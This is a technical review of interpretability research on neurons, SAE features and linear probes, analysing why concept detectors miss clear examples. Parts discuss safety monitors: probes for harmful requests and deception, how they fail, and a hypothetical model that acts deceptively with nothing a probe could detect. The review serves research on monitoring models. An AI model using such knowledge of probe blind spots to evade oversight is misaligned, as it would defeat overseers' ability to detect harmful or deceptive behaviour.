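Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed impossible to describe. A neuron often fired on unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the usual explanation was that networks pack several concepts into each neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative values as two separate *poles*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

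Cammarata warns that the 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron fires strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on voyages in general and on steam engines. It could serve as a *Titanic* detector with a high threshold, but would raise many false alarms with a low one. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". This history explains the combination, but neither "iy" nor "home repairs" would be an accurate name for the detector. Like the descriptions of SAE features, the estimate also covers only what a neuron's firings have in common, so it doesn't show how many mentions of the *Titanic* fail to activate the neuron.

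The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions more formally. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. A language model given a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the passages where it did not fire were random texts, so a description that is too broad could still score well, as in the discrimination test. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token collection. This shows that the descriptions capture something that makes the neurons fire, but not that the neurons fire on most texts that fit their descriptions.

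Tigges and colleagues also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each step raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. The share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures don't conflict with the claim that each neuron has one main function, but a concept could still be spread over many neurons, each of which would detect only some of its examples. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate itself in a later study.

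Two studies from Anthropic's Fellows program, published together in November 2026, distinguish what makes a neuron fire from how its firing affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This rarity makes neurons easier to understand but not necessarily better detectors. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. A monitor that used this neuron to detect password cracking would also flag prompts about the Gospel writer. The neuron's automatic description, produced with Choi and colleagues' method, does not mention "John".

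The second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* by Shone and Dunlap, tests neurons directly as detectors of harmful text. Either Claude, working as an agent, or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their top-scoring passages, their automatic descriptions and an analysis of what they add to the model's output. Neither method involved training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, which looks for texts that resemble a query, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

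This ranking is consistent with the results for SAE features. A well-chosen neuron evidently responds to more than a list of alarming words, and it can be used before anyone has collected examples of the harm. Once labelled examples exist, a trained classifier can combine many neurons to catch cases that each one misses.

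## Do detectors miss because of how the direction was learned or read?

Trained classifiers usually beat single features and neurons, but many of the classifiers in earlier sections also missed clear examples. A miss doesn't prove that the network has no direction for the concept. The researchers may have mislabelled the examples, chosen an unsuitable layer, read the wrong token or trained a probe that depends on a few atypical inputs. Researchers can check for each of these mistakes, often with little effort.

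### Inverted labels and opposite poles

James Henry, an independent researcher, found two labelling problems in his study *Geometric Evolution Maps*, which examines how concept directions change from layer to layer. The second version, from August 2026, corrects the first, from May. The study covers 17 concepts, such as urgency, sarcasm and deception, in 29 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of short texts written by language models. One text in each pair expresses the concept and the other is meant to lack it.

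One of the concepts is *exfiltration*, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. In about 72% of its pairs, the two labels were the wrong way round. The effect on a difference of means is easy to work out. If a share f of the pairs is swapped at random, the computed direction is on average

(1 − 2f)(m₊ − m₋)

With f = 0.72, this is −0.44 times the correct vector. The direction is reversed, so a detector built from it would give higher scores to texts without exfiltration. A held-out test on pairs with the same errors might not reveal the problem, because a perfectly reversed detector would agree with the faulty labels 72% of the time. Henry's measurements of rotation couldn't reveal it either, since they ignore the sign of a direction. Reading some of the pairs would reveal it. Even if only one pair in ten were swapped, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at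 least one swapped pair.

The other problem, which is harder to notice, is that the negative texts for causation, deception and *moral valence* often expressed the opposite pole. For moral valence, they described bad conduct when they should have been morally neutral. When 31 people rated 180 of the pairs, none of the ten pairs for moral valence passed, and causation and deception had pass rates of only about 63%. The other 14 concepts had pass rates of at least 76%.

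Suppose a direction learned from such pairs gives good conduct a score of 1, neutral events 0 and bad conduct −1. Its AUROC on the original pairs is 1.0. But if the name "moral valence" means having moral content, half of the clear examples, those of bad conduct, score below every neutral text. The AUROC for moral against neutral texts is then 0.5, and any threshold low enough to flag bad conduct also flags every neutral text.

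*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), a companion paper, warns that automatic tests of separation can't find this fault, because a probe separates opposites perfectly and its direction is stable. That is true of tests on the same pairs, but scoring neutral texts from another source would probably reveal the fault, since they would score between the two opposites.

The choice of negatives can also make a concept's CAV most similar to that of its opposite. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) trained CAVs for clinical signs, such as regular or irregular blood-vessel patterns, on a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. The CAVs were only 50–65% accurate with random images as negatives, and 60–75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. But with the labelled negatives, the CAV for regular vessels had a cosine of 0.11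 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept's CAV.

Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because the two concepts shared a set of negatives. Directions computed by subtracting the same average share a component, which here could be the presence of any visible vessels. A cosine of 0.11 is small, but the researchers expected opposites to be less similar than other pairs and concluded that the CAVs did not represent the signs they were named for. Comparing the directions of related concepts needs no new data.

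### Averages against trained probes

Even with sound labels, a difference of means can miss a concept that a trained probe finds. Henry compared the difference of means with logistic regression on all 17 concepts in six models. Each comparison used 400 training texts and 100 held-out texts, with both halves of a pair in the same set. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the difference of means. Most of the gap came from the 22 of 102 concept-model combinations where the difference of means scored below 0.95. Logistic regression scored 0.119 higher on average in those cases, but only 0.002 higher in the 54 where the difference of means already reached 0.99.

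The difference of means did badly mainly on threat severity, causation, authorization and deception. On the first three, logistic regression did at least as well as its own average across concepts, so a good direction existed and the difference of means failed to find it. This can happen when examples spread much further in some directions than in others, as in the example near the start.

For deception, logistic regression also did worse than usual, with AUROCs between 0.945 and 0.991. Henry suspects faulty pairs, and the human ratings support that. Deception may also be harder to read from one token at one layer, which would fit the results on lie detection.

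A trained probe can use a coordinate that contains nothing about the concept to cancel noise in another coordinate. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c + e, e), where c is the strength of the concept and e is irrelevant noise. The weights (1, −1) recover c exactly. If the noise in the two coordinates no longer matches in new data, subtracting the second coordinate only adds error. A difference of means would give the second coordinate almost no weight.

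*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports evidence of this kind of instability from training each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and comparing the two least similar versions. Their median cosine was 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.99 in both models for the difference of means. A trained probe can therefore be a more accurate detector than the difference of means even though its direction shows less reliably how the two groups differ.

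However, the difference of means is not always stable. Varshney's split-half test gave consistent directions for a Qwen model with 256 examples per class. When Henry ran a similar test, the average cosine was between 0.966 and 0.975 in seven models, but only 0.760 in Gemma-2-2b. As in Varshney's formula, agreement rises with the number of pairs n, roughly as 1 / (1 + c/n), where c depends on the model and concept. A cosine of 0.95 requires n = 19c, or about 930 pairs for Gemma-2-2b (median c about 49) and 63 for a GPT-2 model (median c about 3.3). These pair counts are extrapolated from a fitted curve, and a separate pilot gave a c of 81 for Gemma. Trained probes still separated the held-out pairs in Gemma-2-2b with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999, so the unstable average did not indicate that the concept was missing. A split-half test reveals this instability before anyone uses the detector.

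### Directions that change with depth

In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running total. Activations at different layers therefore share the same coordinates, so researchers can compare directions across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* computes a difference of means at every layer, and the *separation*, which is the distance between the two means divided by the spread of the examples. Separation rises and falls with depth. Henry divides the network into regions at the low points, then compares the directions at each region's first and last layers.

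The cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a region averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations of concept and model, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. If a researcher computed a direction at the first layer of a typical region and used it at the last, it would capture only 28.5% of the distance between the two averages there, so clear examples could easily fall below the threshold.

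Estimation error probably explains part of the change. The comparison value of 0.97 for two halves of the same data comes from the layers where separation is greatest, and estimates at a region's first layer are noisier. The average also depends on how the method divides up the network, because the direction can change more across a wider region. Each layer's direction is estimated separately, so the figure doesn't prove that one representation rotates. Early layers might instead separate the pairs by vocabulary and later ones by meaning.

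None of this harms a detector that researchers train and read at the same layer, but they still have to choose that layer. The first version of the study recommended the *handoff layer*, just after the end of a region, where the direction was supposed to have settled. To test this, Henry removed the concept direction from the activations at chosen layers and measured how much separation remained at the end of the network. Less usually remained after removal at the handoff layers than after removal at the layers of greatest separation. But the handoff layers are also deeper, so the network has fewer layers left to rebuild the concept.

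The first version included a control for depth, which seemed to confirm the advantage. That control compared several handoff layers, 2.57 on average, with a single alternative layer, whose depth matched only the shallowest of them. The second version matches each handoff layer with its own alternative at a similar depth:

| Handoff layers compared with | Cases in which the handoff layers did better |
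|---|---|
| Layers of greatest separation | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| One layer, matched to the shallowest handoff (old control, re-run) | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| One layer for each handoff, matched for depth | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |

The last result is no better than chance (p = 0.456). The corrected control is also flawed. The deepest region always ends at the final layer, so most comparisons had to use at least one alternative from inside a region. Even so, Henry withdrew the claim that the handoff layer is special and now attributes most of the original advantage to depth.

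These tests measure the effect of removing a direction, not how well it detects a concept. A more direct comparison, on held-out pairs in six models, found that the AUROC of the difference of means differed by only 0.0055 between the handoff layer and the layer of greatest separation, which is within the margin of error. The choice between these two layers therefore seems to cause few misses, at least on texts from the same collection. The pairs were easy to separate at both layers, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect on unfamiliar texts.

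Henry withdrew several other claims from the first version:

- **Attention design.** Models with one common type of attention had seemed to favour the handoff layer far more often than models with another, by 11 of 13 to 2 of 7. With more models and new measurements, the figures were 13 of 17 and 6 of 9. Three models changed sides when Henry measured them again, for unknown reasons.
- **Model size.** The apparent threshold at 400 to 500 million parameters disappeared, because several smaller models did as well as large ones.
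- **Stability after settling.** The study had measured agreement only with the next layer, so it couldn't support the claim that a direction stays stable through the rest of the network. In 45% of the measurements, it had compared the final layer with itself. Without those, the average cosine was 0.828. The first version had reported 0.942.
- **Other methods.** The first version claimed to do better than a method based on principal components, but Henry had never tested this.

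The evidence that directions change with depth survived, although its main figure moved from 0.233 to 0.285.

### Image concepts that disagree between layers

Researchers who work on images had met a related problem earlier. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs for the same concept at two layers have the same effect. Let f be the part of the network that turns an activation a at the earlier layer into one at the later layer. Vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

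f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

They proved that this requires *f* to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly every time *a* moves by v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. For stripes in ResNet-50, even a vector optimised to satisfy the equation did not satisfy it exactly.

The CAVs nevertheless worked well as detectors. In an artificial dataset of coloured shapes, they recognised each shape with more than 93% accuracy at every layer tested, and CAVs for stripes in ordinary photographs exceeded 96%. But the results differed between layers when the researchers used the CAVs to explain the network's decisions. At one layer, a cross seemed to make the class "solid red squares" more likely, and at the next layer less likely. Stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

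To measure conflicts between layers, Nicolson and colleagues calculate |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers at which a concept's measured influence is above that of random CAVs. The score is 1 if all layers give the same result and 0 if they split evenly. Scores averaged 0.841 for the artificial images, with 23% at 0.5 or lower, and 0.868 for the photographs, with 14% at 0.5 or lower. Repeating the analysis at several layers exposes a conflict but doesn't resolve it, and the accuracy of the CAVs doesn't help to decide which layer's result to use. In the melanoma network, the results at two layers were opposite on whether a ruler in the picture made a diagnosis more likely, though the CAVs at those layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

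### A few high-scoring tokens

A good direction at a good layer can still miss if the detector reads the wrong tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied token scores in pictures and texts where people had marked the parts that contain each concept. Each image token corresponds to a small patch. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside a marked part scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from inputs without the concept. But most pictures with the concept contained at least one such token.

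This suggests using the highest token score in each input. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using directions from linear classifiers. The first three collections contain images and the others contain text. The "summary token" is a special token whose activation is meant to represent the whole input. "Asking" means prompting the model to say whether the concept is present.

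| Collection | Random token | Last token | Average | Summary token | Asking | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

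The maximum did best on all six. The last token, a common choice for language models, was about as informative as a token picked at random. Detection usually worked best when the threshold was so high that only 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded it. The exception was SAE features, whose performance hardly depended on how many tokens exceeded the threshold, perhaps because SAE training already sets most values to zero.

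Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. Suppose that the head both reads and writes along the concept direction. Token i's score then changes from sᵢ to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ) and add up to 1 over all tokens j, and λ and γ are positive constants. Tokens with high scores therefore draw mostly on other tokens with high scores. Take an input of 100 tokens, with 98 scores of 0, one of 1 and one of 2, and set both constants to 1. After one step, the scores are about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the top two tokens has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap below them has grown only to 1.13.

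If the head acted many more times, the highest scores would become nearly equal in relative terms. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks end before this happens. They found heads of roughly this kind for every concept they studied, and disabling these heads narrowed the gaps more than disabling random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why some tokens score higher to begin with.

### When the maximum fails

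Whether the maximum or the average works better depends on how the evidence is spread across tokens. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the concept adds 5 to one token's score, the average rises by 0.05, half its standard deviation of 0.1, so a detector using the average would miss many such texts. The maximum of 100 ordinary scores is usually about 2.5, so a score near 5 stands out. If the concept instead adds 0.5 to every token's score, the average rises by five standard deviations, but the typical maximum only rises from about 2.5 to 3. This may explain why averaging beat the last token for vulnerable C functions, while taking maximum values worked best for flaws in Python that often occupy a single line.

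When a detector scores a text by its highest-scoring token, longer texts produce more false alarms. If 2% of harmless tokens exceed the threshold and their errors are independent, 98% of harmless texts with 200 tokens will trigger the detector. To keep false alarms at 1% of such texts, only about one harmless token in 20,000 may exceed the threshold. A threshold chosen on short texts will therefore be too low for long ones.

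Both problems appear in *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), which tested safety probes on three language models. The probes were small classifiers that read only the last token of a prompt. They caught about 95% of plainly stated harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% on a harder test set that contained the same requests. Larger classifiers didn't reliably do better. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all of them the same probe fired when it read the tokens of the request instead of the last token.

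The probe also fired somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, so its firing on the tokens of a harmful request is weak evidence that the signal was present earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score in a harmless prompt averaged 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.229 at the last token. One likely reason is that the probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores on other tokens may mean little. Doda also kept the default threshold of 0.5, whereas Goldberg and colleagues chose theirs for use with the highest score in a prompt.

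Better evidence comes from a model of the whole sequence. Doda trained two simple statistical models, one on the sequences of activations from plainly harmful prompts and the other on those from harmless prompts, and checked which of them fitted a new prompt better:

| Model | Harder prompts caught, last token | Harder prompts caught, sequence | False alarms on XSTest, last token | False alarms on XSTest, sequence |
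|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

A lower threshold can't explain catching more harmful prompts with fewer false alarms. The earlier tokens evidently carry useful information that the last-token probe misses. It is less certain how much of that information concerns harm, because the harder prompts also differ from XSTest's in format, and the sequence models may have responded partly to that difference. Doda presents the sequence models as a way to diagnose failures, not as a finished detector.

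A detector can also learn which tokens to read. EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a blog post, examines one such design. In its basic form, an attention probe computes

s(x) = Σₜ wₜ (v · aₜ), with wₜ proportional to exp(q · aₜ)

where aₜ is the activation at token t, the weights add up to 1, and training sets both v and q. If q is zero, the result is the plain average. If q is a very large multiple of v, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token, so the result is close to the maximum. Training can settle anywhere between the two or select tokens by some other property. The added freedom also lets the probe learn that a certain position or punctuation mark gives the answer away in a particular collection.

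Position causes similar errors in images. When Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs only on pictures with a concept on one side, the CAVs had almost no weight on the other side, so they would miss clear examples there. In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders relied mainly on the top of the image. Adding flipped copies of the training pictures made this CAV more accurate but barely changed how its weights were spread across the image, so the training pictures were only part of the cause.

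### Tracing a probe back to its examples

When a detector works on one collection and fails on another, a list of several thousand weights offers little explanation. In work from the MATS research programme, Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of a few activations:

w ≈ β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + βₖaₖ

Each a is the model's activation for an actual input. As few as ten activations were enough to keep the probe's performance on its task, and a sum of ten is short enough to read. A difference of means is also a weighted sum of activations, but it uses every example, with equal positive weights on the positive examples and equal negative weights on the negative ones.

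The score of a new input x is then

w · a(x) ≈ β₁(a₁ · a(x)) + … + βₖ(aₖ · a(x))

so the detector in effect compares x with ten stored inputs. If the inputs with positive weights in a "malicious request" probe were all blunt commands, a researcher would have good reason to suspect that it had learned the phrasing. The method extends an idea from Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, which rebuilds activations from a collection of other activations. That method adds an activation to the collection when the existing ones can't reproduce it closely enough.

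The sum can also help explain why a probe fails after the model is trained further. Suppose a probe's direction is the activation of one positive input, (4, 2), minus the activation of one negative input, (1, 2). The direction is then (3, 0), and the two inputs score 12 and 3. If fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, the inputs move to (−2, 4) and (−2, 1). The old direction gives both a score of −6, so it no longer separates them. Running the same inputs through the new model and subtracting again gives (0, 3), which restores the scores of 12 and 3. The old direction failed only because the coordinates had changed, and the model lost no information about the concept.

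Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by a wider class of changes, *affine transformations*, which can stretch and shift the activations as well as rotate them. In some cases, these simple changes partly explained why a probe trained on a base model did badly on a fine-tuned version, and the structure of the activations had changed less than other methods suggested. Such changes may also explain why recomputing the harm direction after instruction training greatly improved its recall in Gemma-3.

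Rebuilding a probe from the same inputs can correct for a change in the model, but not for a poor choice of inputs. If the ten inputs share a phrasing, the rebuilt direction will depend on it too. The list can also be interpreted in more than one way, because many activations resemble each other and a different set of ten might work equally well. A shared feature is therefore only a possible explanation, which researchers still have to test, for example on harmless requests with the same phrasing.

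## Do detectors miss because some concepts are not single directions?

Better labels, layers and tokens can fix a detector only if the network has a readable direction for the concept. The network may represent some concepts in another form, such as a circle or a distance from a point. Others may have a direction whose score depends heavily on what else the input contains. In either case, a detector would miss clear examples even if researchers built it correctly.

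### Some concepts or all of them?

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and in the strong version, all or nearly all. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many linear concepts does little to support the strong version, because those concepts may not be typical. A detector for malicious requests needs only that one concept to be linear, but the weak version doesn't guarantee that it is.

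Smith's main argument against the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can behave as if it knows something without storing that knowledge anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a search through many later positions, and no single part of the system need contain the reason. Similarly, a model might act deceptively without any activation that represents deception, so a probe would have nothing to detect. The argument shows that such cases are possible, but it doesn't identify an actual case in a language model.

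Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the part of an activation that SAE directions leave out. They added a linear correction to the SAE's output and looked at what was still missing. As the SAEs grew, this remainder stayed about the same size in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, provided the number of active features per token was similar. SAEs trained on the remainder also reconstructed it poorly and found features that were less interpretable. The remainder may therefore contain something other than undiscovered directions, but nobody has matched it to particular concepts.

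A concept can also fail to be linear because it combines two others. Take a lie, defined as an assertion that contradicts what the speaker believes. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it doesn't, and a second coordinate is 1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. Lies then have the activations (1,−1) and (−1,1), and honest statements have (1,1) and (−1,−1). Both groups average (0,0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. A linear detector would work only if the network also computed the mismatch and stored it separately. Kumar tested four possible forms for deception, but not this one.

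In the Othello network, linear detectors probably miss a stone's colour because colour is not a single direction. Whether a stone is black depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which colour that player has. Linear detectors identified whether a stone belonged to that player almost perfectly but did badly on its colour.

### How other concepts lower a score

Even a concept that has its own direction can be hard to detect when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). A detector for A uses A's own direction, so its score is the first coordinate of the activation.

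| Concepts present | Activation | Score for A |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |

The third input contains A at full strength, yet it scores the same as an input with no concepts. No other method of reading the activations would distinguish the two inputs, because their activations are identical.

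If at most two concepts are ever present, the activation always contains enough information to identify them, but a linear detector may still fail. For example, an input with A at strength 0.3 and B at strength 1 has activation (−0.2, 0.87), so it scores −0.2 for A, while an empty input scores 0. A nonlinear method can recover both strengths, because the point lies between the arrows for A and B, and only one mixture of those two arrows produces it.

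Choosing another direction or threshold would not solve the problem for a linear detector. Replacing B with C in that input gives the activation (−0.2, −0.87). The midpoint between the original activation and this one is (−0.2, 0), which is also the activation of an input with B and C at strength 0.2 each and no A. Any linear detector that detects A in both of the inputs containing it will also falsely detect A in this one.

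Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define the two properties that come apart in this example. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a sum of concept directions multiplied by their strengths, as in the formula near the start. *Linear accessibility* means that each concept i also has a probe vector bᵢ that recovers its strength xᵢ from the activation a with an error below some tolerance ε:

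|bᵢ · a − xᵢ| < ε

This must hold for every input with at most k concepts present. Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions a layer needs in order to store m concepts. The answers leave out constant factors:

| How the concepts are read | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinearly | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linearly | at least k² log(m/k) / log k are necessary, and k² log m are enough |

The k² arises because up to k concepts can interfere at once. To keep their total effect below ε, each may contribute only about ε/k, so the directions must be nearly perpendicular. Random directions achieve this in about k² log m / ε² dimensions, and Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better. They also prove that the same lower limit applies when a detector only has to give a yes-or-no answer by applying a threshold, as long as k is less than √m.

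*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are present at a time. Reading the concepts nonlinearly requires about 920 dimensions, while reading them linearly requires about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which by the same formula would be enough for linear reading only if no more than about 38 concepts were present at a time. These numbers are rough, since the formulas omit constants and nobody knows how many concepts a real model stores or uses at once.

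The limit also applies to the worst possible combination of concepts, and typical combinations interfere much less. If 100 concepts with random directions are present at full strength in 4,096 dimensions, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so a detector would wrongly fire on about 0.07% of inputs and miss about the same share of full-strength examples. Random interference would therefore seldom matter for a single detector, but running detectors for all million concepts would produce nearly 700 false alarms on every input, alongside the 100 correct detections.

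Garg and colleagues also show that the best probe vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts, and need not point along the concept's own direction. Logistic regression can learn such a vector the same way it learns to cancel noise.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe can look accurate if its training examples leave out the combinations of concepts on which it fails. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show this with three artificial concepts in two dimensions. During training, the first concept appeared with the second but never with the third. A linear probe for the first concept did well on such examples but failed when the first and third appeared together.

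They repeated the test with many more concepts and compared linear probes with *sparse coding*, which runs a separate search for each activation to find the few directions whose sum best explains it. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding was 92% accurate on new combinations and linear probes were 83% accurate. When given the true directions, sparse coding reached about 97% even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained information that the probes could not extract. Without the true directions, sparse coding was less accurate than the linear probes on the larger problems because it learned the directions badly from the data.

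The difference almost disappeared on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, where linear probes averaged 95.6% and sparse coding 95.8% over eight text-classification tasks. The tasks did not hold out any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. Interference could therefore explain some failures on unfamiliar data, such as malicious requests in a new style or on a new subject, but nobody has tested this directly on language models.

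### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known multidimensional concepts are circular. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped SAE features with similar directions and found that, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months. The paper counts a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. If latitude and longitude varied independently, for example, they would count as two one-dimensional features.

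A linear probe can still read a circle. For day number n, Engels and colleagues trained one to output two numbers:

cos(2πn/7) and sin(2πn/7)

Together these give the position on the circle. One direction is enough to detect a single day. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the arrow from the centre to Monday gives Monday a score of 1, Sunday and Tuesday 0.62, and the other days less than zero. A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday alone. Another direction would pick out the weekend, since Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. No direction in this plane could pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because a straight line can't separate them from the days in between. The network's other dimensions might help.

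Engels and colleagues call these features linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace, but nonlinear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. They found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

Later work on the same circle suggests that the text before the day's name is more of a problem for detectors than the circle's shape. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected 49,678 short passages from the web that each end with the name of a day, and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at that word. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six, and found that the preceding text shifted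 all seven days in roughly the same way. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23.

If the scatter is bell-shaped and equal in every direction, a threshold halfway between Monday's usual score and its neighbours' would miss about a third of Mondays. Without the common shift, it would miss about one in eight. These are rough estimates for a detector confined to this plane, and one that used the whole activation could do better. But they suggest that context, as in the example with A, B and C, would cause most of the misses, rather than the circular arrangement.

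Gupta and colleagues also doubt that the circle represents continuous time. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday. In the newer experiments, a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed near the line from the centre to one of them and moved towards the centre. A concept with its own direction should behave this way when it is only weakly present. But days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave the same way.

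### A concept stored as a distance

A small text classifier from 2026, designed as a puzzle for interpretability researchers, contains a concept that a linear probe can't detect. The classifier recognises eight properties of short texts, such as whether they contain a question or mention food, with more than 95% accuracy. At one 64-dimensional layer, linear probes detected seven of them with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, a linear probe scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while a small nonlinear network scored 0.99.

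The classifier stores "country" and "food" on almost the same line. The side of zero on which a text falls indicates whether it mentions food, and the distance from zero indicates whether it mentions a country, with *smaller* distances for texts that do. Four made-up positions show why a linear detector fails:

| | No country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| No food | −2 | −0.5 |
| Food | 2 | 0.5 |

Each text with a country scores above one of the texts without a country and below the other, so the AUROC is 0.5. Reversing the direction leaves the AUROC at 0.5, but squaring the positions separates the two groups, because texts with a country then have 0.25 and texts without one have 4. In the actual classifier, the squared position on the food line alone detected countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Countries and food were independent in the test data, so the classifier was not relying on a tendency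 for them to occur together.

Since the model is a puzzle, it doesn't show how often ordinary language models store concepts this way. The other nonlinear example that Engels, Smith and Tegmark mention is a set of "onion-like" features outside any linear subspace. It comes from recurrent networks, an older design, trained on artificial data.

### Concepts that occur together

The estimate of random interference assumed that unrelated concepts raise a score about as often as they lower it. In real text, certain concepts tend to appear together, so their effects can add up instead of cancelling. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the standard picture of superposition is incomplete for this reason. When they trained small networks on records of which words occur together in internet text, the networks arranged related words in clusters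 and circles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularised the standard picture, had already found that correlated concepts sometimes merge into a single feature, in which case a detector for one will also fire on the other.

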